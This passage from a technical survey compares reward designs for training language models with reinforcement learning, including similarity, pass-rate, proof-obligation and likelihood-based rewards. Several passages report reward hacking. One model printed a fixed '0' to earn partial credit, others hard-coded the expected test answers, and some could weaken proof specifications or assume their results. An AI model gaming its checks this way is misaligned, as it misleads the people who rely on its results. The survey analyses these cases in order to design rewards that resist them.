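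Similarity looks less promising for writing whole programs. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four coding models with several rewards and tested them on five benchmarks. The similarity reward raised the original score in 9 of the 20 comparisons, lowered it in 10 and left one unchanged. A reward from running the code raised 12 scores, and one from *static checking*, which looks for errors without running the code, raised 15.

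The similarity reward also had inconsistent effects. It raised one model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 65.2% to 68.9%, but cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, from 13.4% to 7.1%. These results may differ from Wei and colleagues' because a bug fix has to fit into existing code, which limits how different two good fixes can be, while a working program written from scratch may look nothing like the reference.

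### Pointing at a region

Rewarding every correct output equally is much easier when the task is to click on a button. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained models to take a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the color picker" and output the coordinates of a click. The click is correct if it lands anywhere inside a box that a person drew around the right element.

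They considered three rewards:

- The continuous reward was 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the click to the box and D is the largest distance possible on that screen.
- The binary reward was 1 inside the box and −1 outside.
- The stepped reward had six levels. Clicks outside the box earned −1, −0.5 or −0.1, with smaller penalties for nearer misses. Clicks inside earned 0.1, 0.5 or 1, with more for clicks nearer the centre.

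The continuous reward meets the safety condition, because every hit earns 1 and every miss earns less. Yet Feizi and colleagues found that it gave a weak learning signal, although they don't report scores for it. This may be because S₁ is barely higher than S₀. If D is 2,000 pixels, a click that misses by 20 pixels earns 0.99, only 0.01 less than a hit, and a click that misses by 1,000 pixels still earns 0.5. They trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the small difference between a hit and a near miss stayed small.

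They describe the binary reward as more stable but insensitive to the size of an error. About half of the model's misses were by less than a tenth of the maximum distance, so they wanted to distinguish near misses from distant ones. They chose the six-level reward for its performance, but the number of levels made almost no difference in their own comparison. An early model averaged 65.1% on three benchmarks with two levels, 65.2% with four or six, and 64.8% with eight.

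The binary reward may already teach most of what the steps were meant to add. A model's clicks vary from attempt to attempt, so aiming at the centre of a button hits more often than aiming at its edge, and earns more on average even when every hit earns the same. In the reaching experiment, the people who only found out whether they had hit the target also shifted their aim towards where they would hit most often.

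The starting model had also learned from 700,000 labelled examples, which left little for any reward to improve. In the final versions, reinforcement learning on 10,000 new examples raised the average over five benchmarks from 66.4% to 68.4% for the smaller model and from 69.2% to 70.5% for the larger one. In a separate experiment, Feizi and colleagues skipped those 700,000 examples and trained the original small model with a reward of 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, which raised its average from 43.1% to 52.8%.

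This binary reward was not sparse, which is why it worked where exact match on patches failed. The original model already clicked the right element on a fair share of tasks, and any point inside the box counted, whereas a patch had to match one exact string. Designers have less need for a graded reward when they can define success broadly enough that the model sometimes achieves it.

An older comparison also found little benefit from finer rewards. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) trained small networks to copy, reverse, add and multiply by moving over a grid of symbols and writing the answer one symbol at a time. The networks learned which symbol to write from labels and how to move from rewards. The standard reward was 1 for a correct symbol and 0 otherwise. A stepped reward gave 1, 1/2 or 1/3 if the correct symbol was the network's first,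 second or third choice, and a continuous reward was the probability the network assigned to the correct symbol.

Learning with the stepped reward took about as long as with the standard one, but learning with the continuous reward was slower on every task. Learning to reverse a sequence took a median of 3.1 minutes with either of the first two rewards and 59.7 minutes with the continuous one. For adding three numbers, the times were 81.9, 77.9 and 131.9 minutes.

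Zaremba and colleagues had thought a continuous reward might speed up training by conveying more information. They suggest it instead made the task less stable, because the same movements earn different rewards as the network's symbol predictions change, but they didn't test this explanation. "Closeness" here means the network's confidence in the right answer, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a reward measures distance between outputs.

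A second experiment supports the idea that a reliable reward can be better than a frequent one. Zaremba and colleagues varied the number base used for arithmetic. In base 2, a network that has moved to the wrong place still has about an even chance of writing the right digit, so it often earns rewards for bad movements. Learning to add two numbers took 250 minutes in base 2, apparently the time limit, and between 14.5 and 30.9 minutes in bases 3 to 10. Results for the other tasks were less regular. Low lexical scores may cause a similar problem, because they reward resemblance that has little to do with whether the code works.

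### Training on imperfect copies

A designer who has a reference can also use closeness without reinforcement learning. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, start from the observation that cross-entropy treats all wrong outputs alike. Their method makes random changes to the reference and trains the model on the altered copies as if they were labels. An output y at edit distance d from the reference appears with probability

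q(y) = exp(−d/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *temperature* τ controls how far the copies stray. As it approaches 0, the model sees only the reference, as in ordinary training. If only three outputs were possible, at distances 0, 1 and 2, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

There are many more strings at distance 2 than at distance 1, so distant copies can be common even though each one is rare. Norouzi and colleagues therefore first choose the number of edits, accounting for how many strings lie at each distance, and then make that many random edits.

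This method is closely related to reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is −d, and the designer adds a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy to encourage variety. The best policy is then exactly q, so both methods have the same ideal result. Reinforcement learning has to approach that result by scoring the model's own attempts, which are nearly all poor at first. Norouzi and colleagues draw their examples from q, which doesn't change during training, so they can prepare the copies in advance and start with an untrained model. Earlier attempts to train such models directly on rewards started with a model already trained on labels.

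On a speech recognition task, the method lowered the error rate, averaged over four training runs, from 22.2% to 19.9%. The best temperature was 0.9, at which nearly every sequence of 20 speech sounds contained errors, often between 5 and 9. The model thus learned more from label sequences that nearly all contained errors than from correct ones. This can happen because the random errors differ from copy to copy, while the correct sounds recur.

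The gain was smaller for English-to-French translation, where the average BLEU score rose from 36.5 to 36.9 at the best of five temperatures. Training matched the test less closely in translation than in speech. The method made its speech copies with the same kinds of edits that the speech test counted. Its translation copies contained only random word substitutions, whereas BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences.

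The method depends on near copies being nearly as good as the reference. That is reasonable for a transcript, where one wrong sound out of twenty leaves the other nineteen correct. But changing one random character in `return s[::-1]` will nearly always produce code that crashes or returns the wrong text, so a model trained this way on bug fixes would learn mostly from broken programs.

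## Partial credit from tests and proof checks

A designer who can run a program can check several conditions separately and give credit for each one the program meets, without comparing the program with a reference. The conditions are usually *tests*, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's output with a stored answer. Any program that behaves correctly passes, whatever its code looks like.

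Suppose the task is to print the largest number in a list. A program starts with a best value of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This works unless every number is negative, in which case the program prints 0. If four of ten tests use lists with only negative numbers, the program passes the other six.

There are several ways to score a program that passes k of T tests:

- A *pass-or-fail reward* is a binary reward for passing every test.
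- A *pass-rate reward* is k/T.
- A *staged reward* also gives credit for steps that come before passing a test. In Sijwali and Saha (2026), *SecureCodeRL*, a program earns 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. Passing tests raises this to 0.6 + 0.4k/T.
- A *squared pass-rate reward*, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *RefineRL*, is (k\*/T)². Here k\* counts only the tests that the program passes before its first failure.

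The table shows the average reward for three approaches to a problem with ten tests. All the programs run and print something.

| Reward | Always passes 6 tests | Passes all 10 half the time, otherwise none | Always prints the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Staged | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Squared | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0 |

The program's squared score is 0.36 only if the six tests it passes come first. If the first test used a list of negative numbers, the program would earn 0.

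A designer who wants working programs should prefer the approach that succeeds half the time to the one that never does. The pass-or-fail and squared rewards score the first approach higher, but the pass-rate and staged rewards score the one that never works higher. Partial credit can therefore change which approach earns the most reward, as well as how quickly the model learns.

### Two conflicting results

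Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared pass-rate and pass-or-fail rewards with all other settings the same. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems. Each of the 768 updates used 16 attempts at each of 64 problems. The table shows the share of 403 new problems that the models solved.

| Model and method | One attempt, pass-or-fail | One attempt, pass rate | 16 attempts, pass-or-fail | 16 attempts, pass rate |
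|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Using the pass rate as the reward made little difference to single-attempt results, except with Qwen3-4B, where they were worse. Results over 16 attempts were about 2 points worse every time. That is only seven to nine problems out of 403, so this is weak evidence that pass-rate rewards do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

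*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a large benefit from partial credit in a different kind of task, where the model writes programs along with proofs that they work. Each task has a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do for every possible input. A tool called a *verifier* turns the specification into *proof obligations* and reports which ones it can't prove. For the list example, one obligation might be that the result is at least as large as every number in the list, and another that the loop never reads past the end.

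The verifier usually needs *annotations*. For a loop, these include facts that stay true on every pass, for example, that the best value so far is at least as large as every number already examined. In *code generation*, the model writes both the program and the annotations. In *annotation repair*, it receives a correct program and writes only the annotations.

The partial credit is a weighted average over the different kinds of obligation:

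Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c

where r_c is the share of obligations of kind c that the program meets and w_c is the weight of that kind. In code generation, guarantees about the final result have a weight of 1, and safety checks such as staying inside a list have a weight of 0.5. A program that meets three of four guarantees and both of two safety checks earns (0.75 + 0.5) / 1.5, or 0.83. A complete proof also earns a bonus of 2, for a total of up to 3.

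Ma and colleagues trained the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The table shows the share of held-out tasks for which the model produced a complete proof.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Binary reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
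| Partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The binary run had the same set-up and number of training steps as the partial-credit run. In code generation, each run also had a helper, a frozen model trained on annotation repair, which rewrote the annotations in every submission. Partial credit without the helper still reached 88.7%, so the helper doesn't explain the advantage over the binary reward. However, the partial-credit reward also included penalties for cheating that the binary reward lacked, which may explain some of the gain.

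Fine-tuning made the model worse at both tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that a finished proof doesn't show how to repair a failing one. The example solutions were also single responses, while in the test the model could read the verifier's errors and revise its work for up to 20 turns, so fine-tuning may have weakened its ability to revise.

The gains from partial credit carried over to other problems. On a set of Dafny tasks from a different source, the trained model's code generation score rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. On tasks in Rust, which use a different verifier, it rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

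### When every attempt fails

Ma and colleagues attribute the 22.5-point gap in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails. GRPO can't learn from these groups under a binary reward, but partial credit can still rank the attempts. Yet partial credit barely helped with annotation repair, even though the untrained model succeeded on about two thirds of the tasks in both settings.

An average score can hide large differences in how often every attempt in a group fails. If a model has a two-thirds chance of solving any problem, all eight attempts in a group fail only about once in 6,600 groups. If the model instead always solves two thirds of the problems and never solves the rest, all eight attempts fail in a third of groups. The explanation from failed groups works if code generation has many more problems that the model never solves, but average scores can't show whether it does.

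Fu and colleagues also found that partial credit helped where a pass-or-fail reward barely did. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 on about 4,500 competition problems, along with about 4,200 tasks in which it had to check or repair its own earlier solutions. They compared three rewards on two sets of recent problems:

| Reward | 167 problems | 175 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 62.7% | 55.2% |
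| Pass-or-fail | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Share of tests passed before the first failure | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Square of that share | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The training tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Li and colleagues. Most of the repair tasks started from a failed solution, which the model may rarely have fixed. This seems likely because the pass-or-fail reward had so little effect. The partial-credit reward is also stricter than an ordinary pass rate, because it counts only the tests before the first failure.

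In experiments by Li and colleagues, rewarding the pass rate sped up early learning under GRPO. The effect was weaker under RLOO, possibly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences between failed attempts. By the end of training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved almost the same problems with either reward. With GRPO, both versions solved 2,650 of the training problems, neither solved 774, and they differed on only 97.

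The pass rate failed even though its scores varied. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates. The model got plenty of feedback when no attempt worked, but this didn't help it solve the problems it had been failing.

### Whether partial success leads to full success

Unlike a similarity reward, a pass rate can't score a broken program above one that passes every test. But when every attempt in a group fails, the update can only make some failing programs more likely and others less likely. This helps if reinforcing a failing program also makes similar, working programs more likely.

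Li and colleagues tested this on 392 problems where all 16 attempts had failed early in training. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write a correct solution to each. They then made one small update based on the pass rates of the failed attempts, which on average hardly changed the probability of the correct solution. The probability rose noticeably more when they added a rewritten version of the correct solution to the group of attempts.

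They also made a separate update from each failed attempt. In many groups, some of these updates raised the probability of the correct solution and others lowered it, so they largely cancelled out when combined.

Their explanation is that the pass rate is *miscalibrated*, meaning that a higher score doesn't reliably indicate a program closer to being correct. In one problem, the task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12,345. One attempt, which divided very large numbers, passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another attempt used a method closer to the correct solution but passed fewer tests because of a logical error.

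The same thing can happen in the list example if seven of the ten tests use lists in ascending order. A program that prints the last number then passes seven tests, while the program that fails only on negative numbers passes six. GRPO would reinforce the last-number program and discourage the other one, even though the other one needs only a different starting value.

To see how common this was, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed attempt with the correct solution. They divided the attempts into near misses, which needed small repairs, and dead ends, which used a different method, relied on tricks that fit the tests, or were too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of attempt. In 36.5% of those, the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, GRPO reinforced at least one dead end while discouraging at least one near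 miss.

The frequency of these conflicts depends on the judge. With other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the 57.4% fell to between 21.5% and 41.9%, while the 36.5% ranged from 28.8% to 37.4%. Even by the original count, in most problems the best near miss passed at least as many tests as the best dead end, so the pass rate still has some use, though it is unreliable.

The experiments also measure progress towards only one correct solution per problem. An update might make a different correct solution more likely without affecting the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. Some supposed dead ends may also be early versions of a different method that works.

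Proof obligations avoid some of these problems because they cover every possible input. A program that prints the last number can pass any number of tests with sorted lists, but it can't be proved to print the largest number in every list. This may be one reason partial credit worked better for proofs, although Ma and colleagues didn't compare partial credit from proof obligations with partial credit from tests. A partial proof can still be a dead end if completing it requires a completely different program.

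### Giving less weight to easy tests

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of pass rates to the large number of easy tests. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of Qwen3-8B's attempts passed it. In a collection of competition problems, 53% had test sets in which over 90% of the tests were easy.

They argue that easy tests dominate the average reward, so an attempt beats the average mainly by passing more easy tests. The problem comes from tests that most, but not all, attempts pass. A test that every attempt passes doesn't contribute, because it adds the same amount to every reward and cancels out in the advantage. If nine tests use short lists and one uses a very long list, failing the short lists lowers the reward by 0.9, while handling the long one raises it by only 0.1.

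Their method, VeRPO, gives each test the weight

w = exp(−αρ) / N(ρ)

where ρ is the share of current attempts that pass the test, and N(ρ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. Dividing by N(ρ) stops a large set of similar tests from dominating the reward. The exponential gives harder tests more weight, and α controls how much more.

Suppose nine tests have a pass rate of 0.9 and one has a pass rate of 0.1. With α = 1, the nine easy tests have a combined weight of about 0.41 and the hard test has a weight of about 0.90. Passing the hard test is worth about twice as much as passing all nine easy ones, whereas with equal weights it would be worth a ninth as much.

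VeRPO also keeps a pass-or-fail reward, so the model still has a direct incentive to pass every test. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,400 problems and compared VeRPO with GRPO using only a pass-or-fail reward. VeRPO's average score over six benchmarks was 1.26 points higher when the model had one try per problem, and 3.12 points higher when it had up to four tries with feedback in between. The largest gain was on Codeforces competition problems with up to four tries:

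| Reward | Codeforces score |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail, with GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| More weight on hard tests | 35.2% |
| More weight on hard tests, adjusted for similar tests | 37.6% |
| Adjusted weights plus pass-or-fail (VeRPO) | 40.4% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.7% |

The plain pass rate did worse than the pass-or-fail reward here, which agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. VeRPO without partial credit still beat GRPO by 3.1 points, so other differences between the methods probably account for about a third of the 8.8-point gain. The remaining 5.8 points suggest that partial credit can help once it is corrected for easy tests.

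Every attempt earned the same reward in 60% to 70% of groups with the pass-or-fail reward, but in less than 25% of groups for most of training with VeRPO. Using the plain pass rate as the reward also reduced this share substantially but lowered the Codeforces score, so more frequent feedback alone was not enough to produce the gain.

Li and colleagues had also tried giving harder tests more weight, but their model solved slightly fewer problems than with the pass-or-fail reward (40.4% in one attempt and 55.3% in 16). They set their weights in advance using attempts from three models, whereas VeRPO updates its weights as the model improves and adjusts for the number of similar tests. Using pass rates for the first third of training and then switching to pass-or-fail rewards gave 40.6% in one attempt and 57.8% in 16, almost the same as using pass-or-fail rewards throughout.

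When the task is to repair a program, comparing test results before and after the repair is a simpler way to discount easy tests. Ma and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs in real software and to write a proof about the required behaviour. The reward for a patch was the share of failing tests that it fixed, minus the share of passing tests that it broke, plus a bonus for fixing all the failing tests without breaking any others. A patch that changed nothing therefore got no credit for the many tests that already passed. With the annotation helper, the share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without it, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, but there was no statistically clear trend. Ma and colleagues didn't compare this reward with a pass-or-fail one.

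### Credit that is cheap to earn

Partial credit is most harmful when a model can earn it without trying to solve the problem. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Agnostics*, which trained models to write code in less common programming languages. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B earned 1 for a correct Lua program and 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The model increasingly wrote what it called a "draft" answer, a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem.

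We can work out when this pays. Let p be the probability that a genuine attempt is correct and c the probability that it crashes. Its average reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

Printing "0" always earns 0.2, so a genuine attempt earns more on average only if p is greater than c/4. A model that solves 10% of problems and crashes on 50% would average 0.18 by attempting them and 0.2 by printing "0". Crashes are common in an unfamiliar language, which makes printing "0" more likely to earn the higher reward.

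On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the two models trained with partial credit scored 13.3% and 15.6%, compared with 24.8% for a model trained only on full credit. On a separate benchmark, they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0% for the full-credit model. This second result is weaker evidence, because two other full-credit runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9% and 21.6%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the tests shown in the problem statement, but models tended to exploit this by writing the expected answers directly into their programs.

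The staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* is even more generous, since any printed output earns at least 0.6. If wrong answers pass no tests and a crash earns 0.2, a genuine attempt earns more on average than printing "0" only when it is more likely to be correct than to crash. Sijwali and Saha chose the stages because about 25% of failures in their earlier tests came from programs that printed nothing. Their trial doesn't show whether the reward works, because it used 20 problems per model, didn't compare the reward with a pass-or-fail one, and produced only one program that passed any test.

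Staged credit can work if it is small compared with the reward for success. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small model to write programs that build and test other machine learning models. Complete failure earned −10. Each step the program reached, such as loading the data or training a model, added 0.1. A valid solution earned its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

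A program that reached all five steps without producing a valid solution would therefore earn −9.5. If a valid solution scores about 0, an approach that has more than a 5% chance of producing one and otherwise fails completely earns more than −9.5 on average. Yang and colleagues report that partial credit made scores rise faster, and that without it more training runs never produced a valid solution.

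The program recorded its progress by printing messages such as "loaded data". Yang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model insert the commands that print these messages. If the model in training inserted the commands itself, it could learn to print the messages without doing the work.

Proof checks need similar protection. A model could weaken the specification, tell the verifier to assume the result, or add trivial proof obligations. Ma and colleagues fix the number of obligations before the model starts, so adding easy ones doesn't increase the reward. A program that doesn't compile gets 0. Otherwise it would get all the partial credit, because the verifier would report no failures.

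They also check every submission for unproved assumptions and changes to the original specification. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A proof that succeeds only because the model changed the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one that assumes what it should prove scores −2 or less. Submitting nothing scores −1.5, so an honest attempt always scores higher than giving up, and giving up scores higher than assuming what should be proved.

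## Known answers with unknown reasoning

An answer key may give 6 for a word problem about apples without any of the steps. If someone has written a full solution, a model can train on it or continue from its opening lines, as Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) propose in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*. Otherwise the model has to work out the reasoning itself.

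Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, treat the missing reasoning as a *hidden variable*, something that affects the outcome but doesn't appear in the data. The model reads a question x, writes reasoning z and then gives an answer a. Its probability of giving the reference answer a\* is

p = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(a\* | x, z)

The first factor is the probability of writing z, and the second is the probability of answering a\* after z. The sum over every possible z has too many terms to compute, but averaging the second factor over sampled reasoning estimates it.

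Suppose a model reasons soundly about the apples on 20% of attempts and then answers 6 with probability 0.9. On the other 80% it makes a mistake, concludes there are 7 apples, and still answers 6 with probability 0.05. Then the overall probability of answering 6 is p = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

Phan and colleagues raise log p by training the model on reasoning that reaches a\*, as in rejection sampling. An earlier method, STaR, also trained on successful reasoning, but gave too little weight to questions the model rarely solved. Phan and colleagues' method stores one successful piece of reasoning per question and replaces it whenever a new attempt succeeds. If an attempt fails, the model trains on the stored reasoning, so hard questions still contribute to training once the model has solved them. The method beat both STaR and fine-tuning on reasoning written by people.

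### Three rewards for the same reasoning

Once the model has written z, the designer can reward it in three ways:

- With *exact match*, the model writes an answer and earns 1 if it is identical to a\*, and 0 otherwise.
- With a *probability reward*, the designer places a\* after the reasoning and uses π(a\* | x, z) as the reward.
- With a *log-probability reward*, the reward is log π(a\* | x, z).

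The last two don't require the model to write an answer, only to process the reference answer once.

| Reward | After sound reasoning | After the slip | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 on 90% of attempts, otherwise 0 | 1 on 5% of attempts, otherwise 0 | 0.22 |
| Probability | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Log-probability | −0.11 | −3.00 | −2.42 |

The first two averages are equal because, after any given z, the model writes a\* with probability π(a\* | x, z), so this probability is also the average exact-match reward for that z. Averaging over z gives p in both cases. If several answers are correct, the averages are still equal when the reward requires an exact match to a\*, but not when a checker accepts every correct answer.

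Exact match adds unnecessary randomness, because the same reasoning can earn 1 on one attempt and 0 on the next. The probability reward instead gives the reasoning the average of those scores, which lowers the variance of the reward from 0.17 to 0.12 in the example. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prove that gradient estimates using the probability reward have the same average as those using exact match, and equal or lower variance.

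The log-probability reward has a different objective. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

Σ_z π(z | x) · log π(a\* | x, z) ≤ log p

In the example, the left side is −2.42 and the right side is log 0.22, or −1.51. Training on this reward therefore raises a lower bound on log p, the objective that MaxRL approaches by making more attempts. The two sides are equal only if every reasoning trace the model can produce gives a\* the same probability.

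The log-probability reward therefore favours consistency. Suppose a second model gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.2, whatever it writes beforehand. It is right 20% of the time, compared with 22% for the first model, but its average log-probability is much higher, at −1.61. The reward penalises near-certain mistakes so heavily that a model can score higher by avoiding them, even if it is right less often.

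JEPO, a method from Tang and colleagues, tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities from several pieces of reasoning before taking the logarithm. In the example, the bound rises from −2.42 with one piece to −2.16 with two and −1.90 with four.

The probability and log-probability rewards also train the answer differently. Under both, one part of the update reinforces the reasoning according to its reward, and another trains the model to write a\* after that reasoning, as if a\* were a label. The weight of this second part is π(a\* | x, z) under the probability reward, so it is close to zero when the reasoning makes a\* unlikely, and always 1 under the log-probability reward.

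### Short answers

Zhou and colleagues use the probability reward in their method, VeriFree. They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, keeping only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with rewards from a checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that judged whether an answer was equivalent to the reference. The table shows scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas.

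| Model | Before training | Checker | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

On SuperGPQA, a harder set of graduate-level questions, VeriFree led by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The checker's reward also penalized bad formatting and answers that differed in length from the reference, so the lower variance may not explain these small gaps.

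Swapping in the reference answer after a model's reasoning can change the tokens where the two meet, because the tokenizer may merge the last character before the answer with the answer's first character. Zhou and colleagues prevent this by ending the reasoning one character early. Training became unstable without this precaution.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removed the limit on answer length by averaging the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. One unexpected synonym therefore lowers the mean much less than it lowers the product. However, the mean is no longer the probability of a correct answer, and it gives every token equal weight, even when a single token determines whether the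 answer is correct.

They also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to 0. In a method that compares attempts within a group, the subtracted score cancels out, so any benefit would have to come from the cut-off at 0.

Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 questions outside mathematics and tested it on seven benchmarks. Its average score rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. The model scored 52.6% when trained with a rule-based checker and 49.4% with their reproduction of VeriFree. A released model trained with the 1.5-billion-parameter checker scored 52.0%. RLPR's advantage over the rule-based checker was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 42.3% with RLPR and 38.5% with rules.

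Replacing the mean with the product, which is the probability of the whole answer, lowered the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. The paper's reproduction of VeriFree, which kept the limit on answer length, scored 47.6%, so long answers probably caused much of the drop.

### Long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on two tasks with short answers and two with long ones. The table shows the Llama model's results on MATH. *Perplexity* measures how unlikely the reference answer is according to the model. It is 1 if the model assigns every token in the answer a probability of 1, and 2 if it typically assigns each token a probability of one half.

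| Training | Success, choosing the most likely tokens | Success, sampling answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| Binary reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |

All four rewards worked about equally well when the model chose its most likely tokens. When the model sampled its answers, the log-probability reward did worst, but it gave by far the lowest perplexity. This fits the preference for consistency, since a model that avoids near-certain mistakes leaves some probability on other answers, and sampling sometimes picks them.

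The results for long answers were very different. One of the long-answer tasks used about 50,000 mathematical proofs and had no checker. Before training, the Llama model's average log-probability per token of a reference proof was −1.29. At that average, a 200-token proof would have a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Training with the log-probability reward raised the average to −1.11, which would make the probability about 10⁻⁹⁷. The probability reward is practically zero in both cases, whereas the log-probability reward rises from about −257 to −222.

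The probability reward left perplexity on the proofs at 3.62, while the log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only the log-probability reward performs well in every setting, but this depends on counting perplexity as a measure of success for short answers. Compared with the log-probability reward, the mean token probability reward had a perplexity within 0.03 on the long-answer tasks and higher success rates for sampled answers on the short-answer tasks.

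The log-probability reward succeeded on proofs by nearly eliminating the reasoning. The Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, and its perplexity matched that of plain supervised fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that before training, answers tended to have a lower log-probability when the reasoning was longer, which would explain why training shortened the reasoning at first. On tasks with short answers, the reasoning also shrank initially but then recovered.

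Penalizing short reasoning and strengthening the penalty for moving away from the original model both kept the model's reasoning on proofs longer, but made performance worse. First training the model to write proofs after its own reasoning also kept the reasoning length stable, but the resulting model only matched supervised fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on proofs. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and smaller steps, so reasoning may help with long answers but take much more training. The comparison is based on the probability the model assigns to reference proofs, which doesn't show whether it can write valid proofs of its own.

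A later comparison supports the log-probability reward for short answers. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on the same questions with either a binary or a log-probability reward. Both sets of models averaged about 31.5% in mathematics and science, but on general knowledge the models trained with the log-probability reward scored 36.4%, compared with 34.6% for the binary reward.

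The full method also gives each reasoning token its own credit, based partly on the probability the model assigns to that token when the prompt includes the answer. This raised the averages to 34.0% and 37.0%. However, more than half of the improvement in mathematics and science came from AMC23, where a rise from 20% to 30% means four more problems solved out of 40.

### Correct answers in different words

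If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", exact match gives no reward for "Quantum physics is not deterministic." The probability reward has a similar weakness, because reasoning that leads to the full sentence may make the single word "No" unlikely. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their mathematics data, results improved only slightly, but mathematical answers vary less in wording than answers to general questions.

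Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a reward that gives credit for paraphrases. It asks how likely the reference answer is after the kinds of reasoning that lead to the model's answer a. With M sampled pieces of reasoning z₁, …, z_M, the estimate is

R(a) = Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ) · π(a\* | x, zⱼ) / Σⱼ π(a | x, zⱼ)

In the apple example, suppose that when the model means six, it writes "6" half the time and "six apples" the other half. With "6" as the reference, both versions earn about 0.37, while "7" earns 0.04. Exact match would give 1 to "6" and 0 to both "six apples" and "7".

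Xiao and colleagues prove that the average conditional expectation reward is also p. But its updates differ from those of exact match, because training treats R(a) as a fixed number even though it depends on the policy.

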